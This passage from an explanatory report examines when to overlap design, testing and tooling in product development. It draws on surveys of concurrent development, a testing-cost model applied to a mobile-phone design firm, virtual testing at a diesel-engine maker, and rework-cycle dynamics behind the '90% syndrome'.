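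The evidence from computer firms is less favourable. Eisenhardt and Tabrizi (1995), in *Accelerating Adaptive Processes*, compared two ways of developing products quickly. One, which they call compression, treats development as a well-understood process whose steps a firm can squeeze together or overlap. The other, the experiential approach, assumes that the process is uncertain, so the firm has to adapt as it goes. AcaWiki's summary of the study gives the sample as 72 projects from around the world and reports evidence for the experiential approach, at least in fast-changing markets. Terwiesch and colleagues cite the study as a warning that highly structured approaches are likely to fail when markets and technologies change rapidly.

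This fits the idea that overlap works poorly when upstream information settles late. But the study compares whole approaches to development, and firms that follow the compression approach differ from their rivals in more than how much they overlap stages. *Developing Products on "Internet Time"*, by MacCormack, Verganti and Iansiti, has the same limitation. It studied 29 completed internet software projects and, according to AcaWiki, found that more flexible development went with better performance. A flexible process may include a lot of overlap, as long as the team can absorb late changes with little rework, as the carmaker's software team could.

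Ahmad, Mallick and Schroeder analyzed 266 projects in the car, electronics and machinery industries of nine countries, and their results went against the literature that treats concurrent development as a best practice. An average across such varied projects can hide gains in some and losses in others, so this result can still be consistent with the finding that electronics projects gain from overlap when they resolve uncertainty early.

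Mitchell and Nault (2007), in *Cooperative Planning, Uncertainty, and Managerial Control in Concurrent Design*, looked more closely at rework in a survey of 120 healthcare and telecommunications projects. In each project, a firm redesigned a business process, such as order handling (the upstream stage), while developing the computer systems for it (the downstream stage). The survey covered the amount of rework in each stage, the delays, and how closely the two sides had planned together.

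Downstream rework and downstream delay most strongly influenced how late the whole project was. Upstream rework delayed the project only indirectly, by delaying the downstream stage. The analysis controlled for the project's scope, its planned duration and whether people had expected delays. A manager who tracks only the upstream stage could therefore see it finish on time and miss the delay it caused downstream.

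Cooperative planning reduced rework, as Loch and Terwiesch's model assumes. Projects of a kind new to the firm or its industry had more upstream rework, but their teams did no more cooperative planning than teams on familiar projects. Mitchell and Nault conclude that delay is largely under managers' control, because managers can decide to plan cooperatively. The survey only partly supports this, because all of the projects overlapped their stages. The results therefore compare better and worse ways of overlapping and cannot show how long the same projects would have taken in sequence. Respondents who remember a project as smooth may also remember its planning as more cooperative than it was.

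### Why the surveys may misjudge overlap

Terwiesch and Loch's research was also survey-based, and it is hard to report overlap and rework accurately after the fact. Teams may disagree about when a stage began, or count late corrections as part of the original work. If respondents simply remember these things imprecisely, the data will tend to understate the effect of overlap. If they report less rework on projects they consider successful, rework will look more harmful than it was.

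Both the electronics sample and the internet software sample contain only completed projects. If heavy overlap caused so much rework that a firm gave up on a product, that project is missing from the sample, and overlap looks safer than it is. The bias could also favor sequential development, since a firm may cancel a slow sequential project after a competitor reaches the market first.

Completed projects are also hard to compare because managers do not assign overlap at random. If they overlap more on familiar products, where they expect few changes, overlap will look helpful even though those projects would probably have gone well anyway. If they overlap more when a project is already late, overlap will look as if it causes delay.

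In the numerical example, comparing projects only by overlap and finish date would be misleading, even if every manager chose the best overlap. The project with early changes overlaps 84 percent of its downstream stage and finishes 1.7 weeks before the project with steady changes, which overlaps 78 percent. The extra overlap explains almost none of this gap, because raising the second project's overlap to 84 percent would barely change its finish date. The project with late changes overlaps the most and finishes last. To isolate the effect of overlap, researchers need to know when the changes arrived as well as how far the stages overlapped. Terwiesch and Loch partly address this by considering early uncertainty resolution, although managers may still have had reasons for their choices that the data do not capture.

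The surveys are also limited because their measures of success would not reveal undiscovered rework. Terwiesch and Loch measured completion time, and Mitchell and Nault measured delay.

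## Testing and tooling at a mobile-phone design company

Qian's doctoral thesis on new product development, *Structuring NPD Processes* (2009), presents a model that calculates both the finish date and the number of flaws left at release, and applies it to a Chinese firm that designs mobile phones. Qian, Xie and colleagues also published the model in a journal article, *Optimal testing strategies in overlapped design process* (2010). Tahera and colleagues single it out as an exception in a literature that had paid little attention to overlapping testing with design.

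### Three choices about time

In July 2006 the firm employed about 2,600 professionals, most of them engineers, and sold phone designs to manufacturers such as NEC and Kyocera. Qian averaged data from five projects of similar complexity that the firm had completed in the first half of that year.

In each project, engineers drew up a detailed design and then tested it on working samples for an average of 12 working days. These tests exposed flaws such as a microphone that whistled because its rubber holder sat inside the housing. Suppliers normally took 30 days to make the tools for the phone's parts. The engineers then ran more than 100 different system tests on physical prototypes over 15 six-day weeks.

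Detailed design is the upstream stage here, and tooling is the downstream stage. Each has its own tests, and the manager chooses three lengths of time:

- $t_1$, how long to test the detailed design
- $t_s$, how long to wait after those tests begin before starting the tooling
- $t_2$, how long to run the system tests once the tooling is done

Tooling starts on the same day as the design tests if $t_s = 0$. If $t_s = t_1$, it starts after all the design tests are finished, so the two don't overlap.

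Qian assumes that tests find flaws at a rate proportional to the number still in the design. If a design starts with $u$ flaws and the tests have found $m(t)$ of them by time $t$, then

$$\frac{dm}{dt} = b\,[u - m(t)],$$

where $b$ measures how quickly the engineers find and fix flaws. Since $m(0) = 0$, the solution is

$$m(t) = u\left(1 - e^{-bt}\right).$$

The number of flaws left is $u e^{-bt}$, which shrinks by the same share every day.

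In the five projects, the design tests led to an average of 12 changes on the first day, 27 by the end of the third and 50 by the end of the twelfth. Qian fitted a curve with $u_1 = 52$ and $b_1 = 0.23$ a day, so the tests find about a fifth of the remaining flaws each day. Krishnan and colleagues would call this fast evolution. The system tests were slower, leading to 33 changes in the first week and 261 in 15 weeks. Their fitted curve has $u_2 = 321$ and $b_2 = 0.12$ a week, or 0.02 a day.

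To make large and small changes comparable, Qian and the firm's engineers counted each dimension that a change altered as one flaw. Moving a slot, for example, counted as six flaws if it changed six dimensions.

### How early to start the tooling

If the tests expose a design flaw at time $t$, the toolmakers have already worked for $t - t_s$ days. Each flaw affects a share $k$ of that work, so it causes $k(t - t_s)$ days of rework. Flaws found before the tooling starts cause none, because the toolmakers receive corrected drawings. Adding up the rest gives the total rework:

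$$R = \int_{t_s}^{t_1} k\,(t - t_s)\,u_1 b_1 e^{-b_1 t}\,dt = k u_1\left[\frac{e^{-b_1 t_s}}{b_1} - \left(t_1 - t_s + \frac{1}{b_1}\right)e^{-b_1 t_1}\right].$$

Qian put $k$ at 0.013 for this firm, meaning that one design flaw affects 1.3 percent of the tooling work. The table shows the formula's results for 12 days of design tests, first with that value and then with $k$ three times as large. These figures were calculated from the firm's data, and Qian does not print them. The days saved are measured against waiting for the design tests to end.

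| Tooling starts after | Rework | Days saved | Rework if $k$ is tripled | Days saved if $k$ is tripled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 days | 2.2 days | 9.8 | 6.7 days | 5.3 |
| 2.5 days | 1.1 days | 8.4 | 3.2 days | 6.3 |
| 6 days | 0.3 days | 5.7 | 0.9 days | 5.1 |
| 10 days | under 0.1 days | 2.0 | 0.1 days | 1.9 |

The firm used to start the tooling one or two days before the design tests ended, which saved at most two days. Starting on day 0 would have saved almost ten days. Using the recorded daily changes instead of the fitted curve raises the estimated rework slightly, to about 2.4 days, but does not change the conclusion.

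An early start works well here because waiting a day saves less than a day of rework. Each day of waiting delays the tooling by a day and saves $k$ days of rework for every flaw that the design tests will still find. On day 0 about 49 such flaws remain, so waiting a day saves $49 \times 0.013$, or about 0.63 days of rework. Waiting would shorten the project only if more than $1/k$, or 77, flaws remained. With $k$ tripled, the threshold falls to 26, and the number of remaining flaws drops to that level after about two and a half days. The firm's habit of waiting ten days would give the earliest finish only if each flaw spoiled about half of the tooling work done so far.

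However, the firm had little experience from which to estimate $k$. Its toolmakers had overlapped with only the last day or two of design tests, when the engineers made about three changes. Nobody had seen how 50 changes would affect tools that suppliers had begun on day 0. The tripled case is therefore a useful check, and even in that case an immediate start saves more than twice as much time as the old practice.

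Rework costs money, so the cheapest time to start tooling can be later than the time that gives the earliest finish. Qian estimated the cost of rework at $700 a day, mainly from engineers' wages. With 12 days of design tests, starting tooling on day 0 is cheapest if each day of delay costs the firm more than about $1,200. If a day of delay costs $250, the cheapest start is after about three and a half days. If delay costs nothing, there is no reason to overlap tooling with testing.

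The wage figure may leave out scrapped steel or a supplier's charge for recutting a mould. If rework really costs $10,000 a day and delay costs $3,000, the best start is about day 4, still well before the firm's usual time.

### Why overlap changes how long to test

Design flaws that the upstream tests miss also spoil downstream work. The toolmakers have $w_2 = 740$ tasks and get $a_2$ of them wrong by themselves. Each missed design flaw affects a share $k$ of the remaining tasks, so the system tests begin with

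$$u_2 = a_2 + k\,(w_2 - a_2)\,u_1 e^{-b_1 t_1}$$

flaws. The fitted total of 321 implies that $a_2$ is about 302. By this reckoning, every design flaw that gets through the first tests adds nearly six flaws to the product.

After the system tests, $N = u_2 e^{-b_2 t_2}$ flaws are left. The total cost that depends on the three choices is

$$C = c_d\,(t_s + R + t_2) + c_1 t_1 + c_2 t_2 + c_r R + c_q N,$$

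with these estimates from the firm:

| Symbol | Cost | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| $c_d$ | A day of delay | Less than $5,000 |
| $c_1$ | A day of design tests | $500 |
| $c_2$ | A day of system tests | $1,100 |
| $c_r$ | A day of tooling rework | $700 |
| $c_q$ | A flaw left at release | $3,000 |

Project managers supplied the cost of delay by estimating what the firm would lose if a phone came out a month late.

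Qian proves that the best overlapped plan has longer design tests and shorter system tests than the best sequential plan. Suppose that a day of delay costs $3,000 and a day of design tests costs $500. In a sequential project, another day of design tests also delays the tooling, so it costs $3,500 in all. If the tooling has already started, the same day costs $500 plus the rework from any flaw found that late. After 18 days of tests, that rework costs only about $150 a day, because few flaws are left to find. The engineers should therefore test the design for longer when the stages overlap. Fewer flaws then reach the tooling, and the system tests can end sooner.

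If each day of delay costs $3,000, the formulas give the following plans. The release day is counted from the start of the design tests.

| Plan | Tooling starts | Design tests | System tests | Release | Flaws left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The firm's practice | day 10 | 12 days | 90 days | day 130 | 53 |
| The same tests, tooling at once | day 0 | 12 days | 90 days | day 122 | 53 |
| Best sequential plan | day 10.9 | 10.9 days | 78.2 days | day 119 | 68 |
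| Best overlapped plan | day 0 | 18.5 days | 75.0 days | day 108 | 68 |

The best overlapped plan releases the phone about 22 days earlier than the firm's practice, but only about seven of those days come from overlap. The other 15 come from shorter system tests, and the phone goes on sale with about 15 more flaws.

The best plan costs about $32,000 less per project than the firm's practice. Starting the tooling immediately, with both sets of tests unchanged, would save about $22,000 without adding flaws at release. Because some of the estimates are uncertain, this smaller change seems the better first step.

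Qian advised the firm to lengthen its design tests and start the tooling much earlier. A large overlap between the two was still best when delay cost $1,000 a day or more, even if every estimate was 20 percent off in the unfavourable direction. But Qian worked out this plan from finished projects, and the thesis reports no project that followed it. The firm's records cover how its engineers found flaws under the old schedule, so it is unknown whether they would have found them as quickly with toolmakers already at work, or how many changes the suppliers would have accepted.

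### How many flaws remain at release

The last two plans in the table leave the same number of flaws, although one overlaps the stages and the other does not. This holds for any plan that includes some system testing. Another day of system tests costs $c_d + c_2$, because it delays the release and uses engineers and equipment. It finds $b_2 N$ flaws and saves $c_q$ on each. The firm should stop testing when the two amounts are equal, that is, when

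$$N^* = \frac{c_d + c_2}{c_q\,b_2}.$$

The number of flaws left at release depends on the costs of delay, testing and escaped flaws, and on how fast the system tests work. The formula does not include when tooling starts or how long the design tests last. If overlap or poor design tests send more flaws downstream, the system tests therefore take longer to reach $N^*$.

| Cost of delay per day | Flaws left at the best stopping point | System tests needed, starting from 321 flaws |
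|---|---|---|
| $0 | 18 | 24 weeks |
| $1,000 | 35 | 18 weeks |
| $3,000 | 68 | 13 weeks |
| $5,000 | 102 | 10 weeks |

The firm's 15 weeks of system tests would be the cheapest choice if delay cost about $2,100 a day. By this reasoning, a firm for which delay costs more should test for less time and knowingly sell a phone with more flaws. Costly delays also push firms to overlap their stages, so heavily overlapped products may well reach customers with more flaws even if the overlap did not cause them.

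The formula applies only where $t_2$ is positive. System testing finds about six of the 321 flaws on its first day. If delay costs $3,000 a day and an escaped flaw costs less than about $640, finding those six does not justify a day's delay, and releasing the phone without system tests is the better choice under the model.

Qian also finds the cheapest plan for a firm that sets a limit on $N$ in advance, much like a release gate. A strict limit has the same effect on the plan as a high cost per flaw. If delay costs $3,000 a day, a firm that allows ten flaws at release is planning as if each escaped flaw cost $20,500. It would need about 29 weeks of system tests, again starting from 321 flaws.

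### If the launch date is fixed

In Qian's model the release date can move. If a problem with a mould delays the tooling by 18 days, the phone comes out 18 days late but with the same number of flaws, because the engineers still test until another day of testing is no longer worth its cost.

Many firms cannot move the date, perhaps because a manufacturer has booked a factory or wants the phone in shops before a holiday. This is the situation that Joglekar and colleagues modelled. At the phone company, an 18-day setback under a fixed date would take three weeks from the system tests. With 12 weeks of tests instead of 15, Qian's fitted curve gives

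$$321\,e^{-0.12 \times 12} \approx 76$$

escaped flaws instead of about 53. At $3,000 each, the additional 23 flaws cost $69,000 after release. The project's schedule would show a launch on the planned day and no delay.

The curve probably overstates this loss. In the five projects, weeks 13 to 15 of the system tests led to 13 changes, compared with the 23 the curve implies. Missing those 13 would have cost $39,000.

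Cutting three weeks of tests can save money if the firm can then release earlier, because it avoids 18 days of delay and testing costs. If each day of delay costs $3,000, the total saving is $73,800, slightly more than the cost of the 23 extra flaws. At $2,000 a day, the saving falls to $55,800 and the firm loses money on the cut. If the release date is fixed, the cut adds flaws without bringing the release forward.

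A fixed launch date also makes a successful overlap more useful for quality. If the firm starts the tooling on day 0 and keeps its launch date, it gains almost eight days for system tests. About 45 flaws would then remain at release instead of 53. In this case, the number of remaining flaws falls if the early start saves time overall and rises if the rework takes longer than the overlap.

Software teams that release on a fixed schedule face the same problem. *What Should a Software Team Spend on Agents?* (2026) simulates such teams, with both people and AI agents, and counts every bug still unfixed on a release date as escaped, whether or not anyone knows about it. The simulated teams can stop adding features for the last part of each cycle and use that time for quality assurance and fixing bugs. This freeze protects some testing time from late design work, but the team adds fewer features.

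### Whether tests find a constant share of the remaining flaws

All the figures for escaped flaws depend on the assumed shape of the testing curve, because undetected flaws can't be counted directly. The total of 321 is an extrapolation from 261 recorded changes. The five projects fit the curve only roughly. The last three weeks of system tests found fewer flaws than the curve predicts, while the last four days of design tests found more, eight instead of five.

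Research on software gives more reason to expect a long tail of hard-to-find flaws. Much of it concerns fuzzing, automated testing that feeds a program huge numbers of generated inputs. *Large-Scale Empirical Analysis of Continuous Fuzzing* (2025) cites a seven-day experiment in which the amount of code the tests reached grew roughly with the logarithm of time, and another study in which the number of bugs found rose with the amount of code reached. If the number of bugs found follows a logarithmic curve, each doubling of testing time reveals about the same number of additional bugs, and the total has no ceiling like 321.

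*Will AI Make Cyber Swords or Shields* (2022) reaches a similar conclusion about security vulnerabilities. Their discovery rate falls as a power law, which in the long run declines much more slowly than Qian's exponential, so some vulnerabilities are found only after a very long time. Faster testing may not remove the problem, because *UltraFuzz* (2020) cites an empirical law that finding linearly more bugs in the same time takes exponentially more machines. However, parallel fuzzing sped up more than proportionally in that paper's own experiments, which may be evidence against the law.

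These studies covered software rather than plastic phone parts, so they cannot be used to estimate how many flaws the handset tests missed. But if the true curve has a long tail, the tests missed more flaws than Qian's figures imply. The case for starting the tooling early also depends on most flaws turning up in the first few days, so it would be much weaker for tests that reveal flaws only late.

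In the model, testing is continuous and each test needs no setup time. That suits a firm with dozens of samples at hand. Qian built a second model for a refrigerator maker whose tests came in rounds costing about $3,000 to $18,000 each. In that model, the next stage should start just after a round of tests ends. The number of flaws still to come stays the same until the round is over, so if waiting one day is worthwhile, so is waiting for the results.

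Qian also assumes that the toolmakers learn of every change immediately and that telling them takes no time, whereas Loch and Terwiesch's model adds time for each exchange. Qian justifies the assumption by noting that passing on information took the phone company relatively little time. Starting on day 0 saves nearly eight days more than the firm's old practice did, so the advice holds unless meetings and delayed messages use up all of that time.

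Other models by the same research group include communication. Lin, Qian and colleagues (2010), in *Overlapping and communication policies in product development*, treat both overlap and communication as costly and apply their model to a refrigerator project. *Optimal overlapping and functional interaction in product development* (2009) calculates how much departments should interact during the overlap, again using a handset design company as its case.

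### What an escaped flaw costs

Qian's figure of $3,000 per escaped flaw comes from the firm's service records. Qian multiplied the number of faulty phones customers returned by the average cost of repairing one, then divided the result by the number of design problems the service centre had reported. The figure covers repairs but not sales lost when customers kept a faulty phone and bought a different brand the next time.

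The estimated cost of an escaped flaw may also use a different unit from the rest of the model. The test data count altered dimensions, but Qian does not say whether the service centre's problems were converted in the same way. If they were not, and a typical problem altered six dimensions, each escaped flaw, as the model counts them, would cost $500. With delay at $3,000 a day, the best plan under the model would then include no system tests. Because the recommended length of the system tests depends so heavily on this estimate, it is less reliable than the advice to start the tooling early, which holds across a wide range of assumptions.

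The model also assigns every flaw the same cost, but the flaws that escape testing are unlikely to be a random sample. In *What Makes Software Bugs Escape Testing?*, Cotroneo, De Rosa and colleagues (2026) compared 7,128 software defects that surfaced after release with an equal number that developers caught before release in the same open-source projects. In C and C++ programs, the median time from opening a report to closing it was 25 days for escaped defects and 14 days for the others. In Java programs, it was 28 days and 14 days. Escaped defects were more common in older code and, in the C and C++ projects, also in code that developers had changed often.

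A report can stay open for weeks without anyone working on it, so these times do not measure cost directly. Cotroneo and colleagues also identified escaped defects partly by whether the report came from outside the project or read like a user's, and exchanges with outsiders may take longer. Still, the difference suggests that flaws left after testing tend to be harder to deal with than those that tests catch. If the same is true of phones, the last weeks of system tests are worth more than the model implies.

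An average cost estimated from a few projects can also miss rare disasters. Suppose that one escaped flaw in a thousand leads to a recall costing $10 million. The average cost of a flaw then rises from $3,000 to $13,000. If delay costs $3,000 a day, the best number of flaws to leave falls from 68 to about 16, which would take 25 weeks of system tests to reach. Five projects with a few hundred flaws each would probably include no such recall, so the firm couldn't tell from its records that it should test for nearly twice as long.

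Some flaws may have no meaningful $c_q$. A refund makes up for a whistling microphone, but not for a battery that burns someone. The formula treats every harm as an expense the firm can pay later, so it allows any flaw at release if delay costs enough. To rule out a particular kind of harm, the firm has to set a separate limit on the flaws that could cause it and keep testing for them however much the delay costs.

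## Redesigning a diesel engine before its tests are finished

At the phone company, the first three of twelve days of design tests led to more than half of the resulting changes. At the diesel-engine manufacturer, one endurance test reveals almost nothing in its first four weeks, yet engineers often start redesigning before it ends. Tahera and colleagues held 18 interviews with eight engineers at the UK-based manufacturer between 2011 and 2014. They found that the company overlapped testing with redesign mainly because its schedule left no alternative.

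### Why the company had to overlap

The company develops each engine in three rounds. The first shows that the technology can perform as required, the second verifies the chosen design, and the third checks the engine in its production form. In every round, engineers design the engine, order parts, build prototypes and test them, and the results should guide the redesign for the next round. Each round ends with a gateway review on a fixed date.

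Tests often ran past these reviews. Tahera, Earl and Eckert report in *Integrating Physical and Virtual Testing to Improve Confidence in Product Design* that new test parts took four to six months to arrive. If the parts came late, the test started late, and the engineers could not make up the time by shortening the test. Even when a component broke, they usually replaced it and continued, to learn how the others held up. Other projects had already booked the test beds, so a delay to one engine could also delay the next.

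Sometimes the engineers tested with a substitute. If a new piston had not arrived, they could use a prototype piston or simulate the engine on a computer. In an example from *Optimizing overlap between testing and design in engineering product development processes* (Tahera, Eckert and Earl, 2013), such a substitute might remove 30 percent of the risk instead of the planned 50. The engineers would still have to test the real piston later, and the round would overlap with the next.

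The schedule leaves little time for the thermal test of the cylinder head. *Testing in the incremental design and development of complex products* (Tahera, Wynn and colleagues, 2018) reports that the company needs three months to get the parts, two weeks to build the engine, two months to run the test and two weeks to process the results, a total of six months. The company runs the test in the second round and now normally repeats it in the third. If the engineers waited for the first results, spent eight weeks on the redesign and only then ordered new parts, the two tests and the redesign would take about 14 months of a project that lasts 18 to 24.

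Orders for the next round therefore had to go out earlier, so the engineers began the redesign at the review, using whatever results they had. Tahera and colleagues point out that if a component then failed late in the test, the engineers might have to change its material and order it again. The engineers expected an early start to cause 14 days of rework, but that estimate covers only design work. A second three-month wait for parts would delay the project far more.

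### What an unfinished test can tell

Designers choose a target value, and each decision brings them closer to it. A test measures a value the engine already has, without changing the design. In an example from Tahera and colleagues, designers expect an engine to produce between 190 and 195 kilowatts, with a margin of 2 kilowatts. If its output on the test bed falls outside that margin, the design has a flaw.

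They call the gap between the expected and the measured value the deviation. At time $t$ in the test it can be written as

$$\Delta(t) = x_{\text{expected}}(t) - x_{\text{measured}}(t).$$

The expected value can change during the test because every engine loses some performance with use. Engineers therefore set an acceptable margin for each point in the test, such as after 200 and 500 hours. An engine is under-designed if it falls below the margin and over-designed if it stays above it. Engineers use the size of the deviation to determine how much to change the design.

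When the test starts, the designers assume a deviation of zero because they have no evidence against the design. For the redesign they need the deviation at the end of the test, $\Delta(t_f)$, but if they start at the gateway review, at time $t_n$, they know only $\Delta(t_n)$ and have to guess how it will change by the end. Of two engines that are each 1 kilowatt below expectation halfway through a test, one could finish 1.2 kilowatts below and pass, while the other finishes 5 kilowatts below and needs a new design. In the casing example, by contrast, the designers had a range they could trust, which limited how far the final depth might move.

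In 2013, Tahera and colleagues drew test results as a narrowing range, as Krishnan and colleagues had done for design. By 2017, they argued that a narrowing range may not suit testing. Their replacement is also simplified, because it assumes that the deviation only grows.

Daily readings give an incomplete picture of fatigue. Sensors record the engine's behaviour every 24 hours, but engineers fully examine it for wear, leaks and cracks only after the test. An engine can complete the test and still contain a component too worn to accept. Much of the evidence from this test emerges in its last few days.

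### Early starts and late surprises

The thermal test rapidly changes the temperature of the engine's coolant. When part of a cylinder head heats up, the cooler metal around it keeps it from expanding freely, which compresses it. When that part cools, the surrounding metal keeps it from shrinking freely. The review *Recent Progress in Creep-Resistant Aluminum Alloys for Diesel Engine Applications* describes this cycle as the most important cause of failure in aluminium cylinder heads, typically in the narrow strip of metal between the valves.

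Each cycle takes seven minutes, and the engine has to complete at least 8,500 cycles, or about 1,000 hours of running. The company spreads them over eight weeks, at roughly 150 a day. The test is meant to put the engine through the conditions of its whole working life. The engineers told Tahera and colleagues that they can judge the engine more accurately in the last week, after 7,000 to 7,500 cycles, but that the final examination may still surprise them.

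The table compares the engineers' earliest start, on day 28, with a start in the last week. Overlap saves time if $d_e + d_x$ is below 57 days.

| Redesign starts after ($d_e$) | Rework ($d_x$) | $d_e + d_x$ | Against waiting for the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28 days | 14 days | 42 days | 15 days sooner |
| 50 days | none | 50 days | 7 days sooner |
| 50 days | 14 days | 64 days | 7 days later |

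Cautious engineers who wait until day 50 to start the redesign can save at most a week. If the final examination then reveals a flaw that takes two weeks to rework, they finish later than if they had not overlapped design and testing at all. Waiting makes a surprise less likely, but it also leaves less of a head start to offset the rework.

The last row needs explaining because by day 57 the team has been redesigning for only a week. If only its drawings were affected, the team could discard them, start again and finish no later than under the sequential plan. It loses more than that week only if other work must also be undone, such as parts that a supplier has begun to make or components that colleagues have altered to fit the new cylinder head. The engineers' figure of 14 days may also include changes that the test would have required under a sequential plan too, and overlap does not cause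 those.

The length of the redesign is also uncertain. The 2017 study gives eight weeks, but in 2013 Tahera and colleagues gave two weeks for the same example, after scaling all the durations to protect the company's confidentiality. The 2017 study also describes 14 days of rework as doubling the redesign, which fits two weeks better than eight.

The difference matters because the redesign cannot be final until the test ends. A two-week redesign that starts on day 28 is ready on day 42, and the team then waits for the remaining results. If these cause 14 days of rework, the team finishes on day 71, the same day as if it had started after the test. Starting before day 43 would help only if the company were willing to order parts without the last results. With an eight-week redesign, the team is still working when the test ends, so it spends none of the head start waiting.

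### Predicting the rest of the test

Tahera and colleagues propose running a simulation, which they call virtual testing, alongside the physical test. The engineers build a computer model of the engine under the test's conditions and compare its results with the real engine's after the same number of cycles. Running 150 cycles takes a day on the test bed but might take two hours in the model. Where the results differ, the engineers adjust the model, and they repeat the comparison with each new set of readings until the model reproduces them. They then run the model ahead to the end of the test.

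For the thermal test, the engineers would set up the model using the first 28 days of readings and records of earlier engines. Fatigue would have begun to appear by then, and they would spend another seven days calibrating the model against new daily readings. Simulating the remaining 3,000 to 3,500 cycles would take about a day. The redesign could then start on day 36, with a prediction of how the test would end, while the engine stays on the test bed.

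The team starts eight days later than it would without the simulation, so the project gains time only if the prediction removes more than eight of the 14 days of rework. The engineers thought that waiting beyond day 36 would save only a few more days of rework. If three days of rework remain, the redesign finishes three days sooner than it would with a start on day 28. The schedule gain is small, but the team also avoids 11 days of wasted work and is less likely to order the wrong parts. The gateway review must be late enough to allow the wait, because a review on day 30 would come before the model is ready.

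The simulation has costs of its own, which Tahera and colleagues write as

$$C_{vt} = C + \sum_i (X_i + Y_i) + M T_v.$$

Here $C$ is the cost of building the model, $X_i$ the cost of the $i$th meeting between the test and simulation engineers, and $Y_i$ the cost of the adjustments that follow it. Keeping the model running costs $M$ per unit of time for a period $T_v$. Tahera and colleagues put no figures on these costs, but most of $C$ should not recur when the company repeats the test in the next round. Physical testing is expensive enough to make the comparison worthwhile. The company's business manager told them that it took up around 55 percent of the research and development cost of one generation of engines.

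The harder problem is predicting damage that has barely begun. A model can match five weeks of readings from a sound cylinder head and still miss the crack that would appear in week eight. Tahera and colleagues raise this problem but say this company's model could predict such damage, because the company's engineers have built similar engines and run most of the same tests for many years. The prediction of late damage therefore depends heavily on what happened to earlier engines.

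Simulation is most reliable for designs that change little. The company that Tahera and colleagues studied limits how much of a new engine may differ from previous ones, with targets between 18 and 25 percent. Its verification and validation manager told them that simulation might be enough to assess a cylinder block that is a scaled version of an old one, since the engineers already know where the stress is greatest. They would physically test a block with a new design. For some parts, such as seals, a virtual test may be too complex, slow or inaccurate to use. If a physical test reveals most of its information early, the engineers can start redesigning without a simulation.

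Fatigue predictions can also be some way off even when engineers consider them good. Zuo, He and colleagues (2024), in *A Modification of the Ostergren Model for Thermomechanical Fatigue Life Prediction*, built a model from data on one die-casting steel and applied it to another. Its predictions were mostly within a factor of 1.5 of the lives measured in tests. With an error that large, a cylinder head predicted to last 10,000 cycles could crack after about 6,700 and fail the test. A model calibrated on the engine under test may do better, but the diesel study does not measure by how much. Two experienced engineers worked out the day-36 example from their own estimates, and a senior engineer at the company judged the method promising. A trial in which the engineers recorded a prediction on day 36 and compared it with the engine on day 57 would be stronger evidence.

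### Overlapping a whole set of tests

Tahera and colleagues also simulated several tests, including vibration, fatigue and wear, run either one after another or overlapped. In the overlapped plan, the fatigue test starts as soon as a virtual vibration test has predicted the results it needs, which takes about two days instead of three.

They gave each test a shortest, an expected and a longest duration, and simulated each plan 10,000 times with durations drawn at random. For the overlapped plan, they also varied the probability that starting early would cause rework.

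| Plan | Mean duration | Standard deviation | Finished within 25 days | Finished within 26 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequential | 28.91 days | 0.94 days | none | under 1 percent |
| Overlapped, 20% likelihood of rework | 22.80 days | 1.96 days | 81 percent | 86 percent |
| Overlapped, 30% likelihood of rework | 23.04 days | 2.29 days | 73 percent | 80 percent |
| Overlapped, 50% likelihood of rework | 24.05 days | 3.07 days | 56 percent | 65 percent |

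At a 30 percent likelihood of rework, overlapping design and testing shortens the average completion time by almost six days compared with doing them in sequence, but more than doubles the spread. At 50 percent, it still shortens the average by nearly five days. The spread also matters to a manager who has promised a date. When the likelihood of rework rises from 30 to 50 percent, the average grows by only one day, but the chance of finishing within 25 days falls from 73 to 56 percent.

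The standard deviation understates this risk somewhat. If the durations at 30 percent followed a bell curve, about 80 percent of the runs would finish within 25 days, but only 73 percent did in the simulation, probably because a repeated test adds several days at once. Tahera and colleagues suggest that it can be worth delaying a later test slightly to give the engineers more time to calibrate the virtual one. The plan may then take a little longer on average but be more likely to meet its target.

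The durations in the simulation are fictitious, again to protect the company's confidentiality, so the six days are not an estimate of what the company would save. To keep the exercise simple, Tahera and colleagues also ignored knock-on rework in later tests. This favours the overlapped plan, because only that plan has tests that start on predicted results. Including knock-on rework would increase the overlapped plan's average duration and probably widen its spread.

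The likelihood of rework is also an assumption, set to the same value for all the overlapped tests. The simulation shows what the company would gain if better virtual tests cut that likelihood from 50 to 20 percent, but not whether better tests would have that effect. To find out, the company would have to record how often the completed physical tests proved its predictions wrong.

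## Hidden rework in a chip development project

The diesel engineers could plan for rework because they knew their test was still running. On other projects, managers count work as finished and learn only later that much of it is flawed. *Overcoming the 90% Syndrome* (Ford and Sterman, 2003) describes a chip project it calls Rattlesnake, whose 34-week schedule left no time for rework. At the original deadline, the project appeared 79 percent complete. But tests of the first prototype revealed major problems, tests of the second revealed more, and the project ended in week 81.

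In the pattern Ford and Sterman call the 90% syndrome, a project reaches about 90 percent completion on schedule, then stalls and takes about twice as long as planned. A senior manager at one company told them that its products took 225 percent of the projected time on average, with a standard deviation of 85 percent.

### The rework cycle

System dynamics, a method for simulating how quantities build up and drain away over time, explains the stall with the rework cycle. When a team completes some work, any flawed part counts as complete until a test exposes it. The team then has to redo that part and may get it wrong again. Cooper's *The rework cycle* presents the cycle as a way for managers to track the quality of completed work as well as its amount.

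The simplest version has three stocks, which are quantities that grow or shrink over time: work still to do ($W$), undiscovered rework ($U$) and sound work ($D$). The team completes work at a rate $p$, a share $f$ of it is flawed, and tests expose flawed work at a rate $r$. Then

$$\frac{dW}{dt} = r - p, \qquad \frac{dU}{dt} = fp - r, \qquad \frac{dD}{dt} = (1-f)\,p.$$

Nobody can yet tell $U$ from $D$, so reported progress is

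$$\frac{D + U}{W + U + D}.$$

The denominator is constant and the numerator grows at the rate $p - r$, so progress stops when tests return flawed work as fast as the team completes tasks, even if everyone is working at full speed. Earned value, a common reporting method that compares spending with each task's budget, does not show this. PMI's *The rework cycle* criticises it for leaving out rework.

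Suppose a project has 100 tasks and the team completes up to ten a week, so it plans for ten weeks. Four in ten tasks come out flawed, whether the team is doing them for the first time or again. That share is realistic for some kinds of work. *Overcoming the 90% Syndrome* (Ford and Sterman, 1999), an earlier version of the 2003 paper, cites a finding that 40 percent of the code in large commercial software projects needed rework. Tests start in week 10 and expose up to ten flawed tasks a week.

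| End of week | To do | Reported complete | Undiscovered rework | Sound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 50 | 50 | 20 | 30 |
| 9 | 10 | 90 | 36 | 54 |
| 12 | 10 | 90 | 18 | 72 |
| 14 | 10 | 90 | 6 | 84 |
| 16 | 4 | 96 | 2 | 94 |
| 20 | under 1 | 99 | under 1 | 99 |

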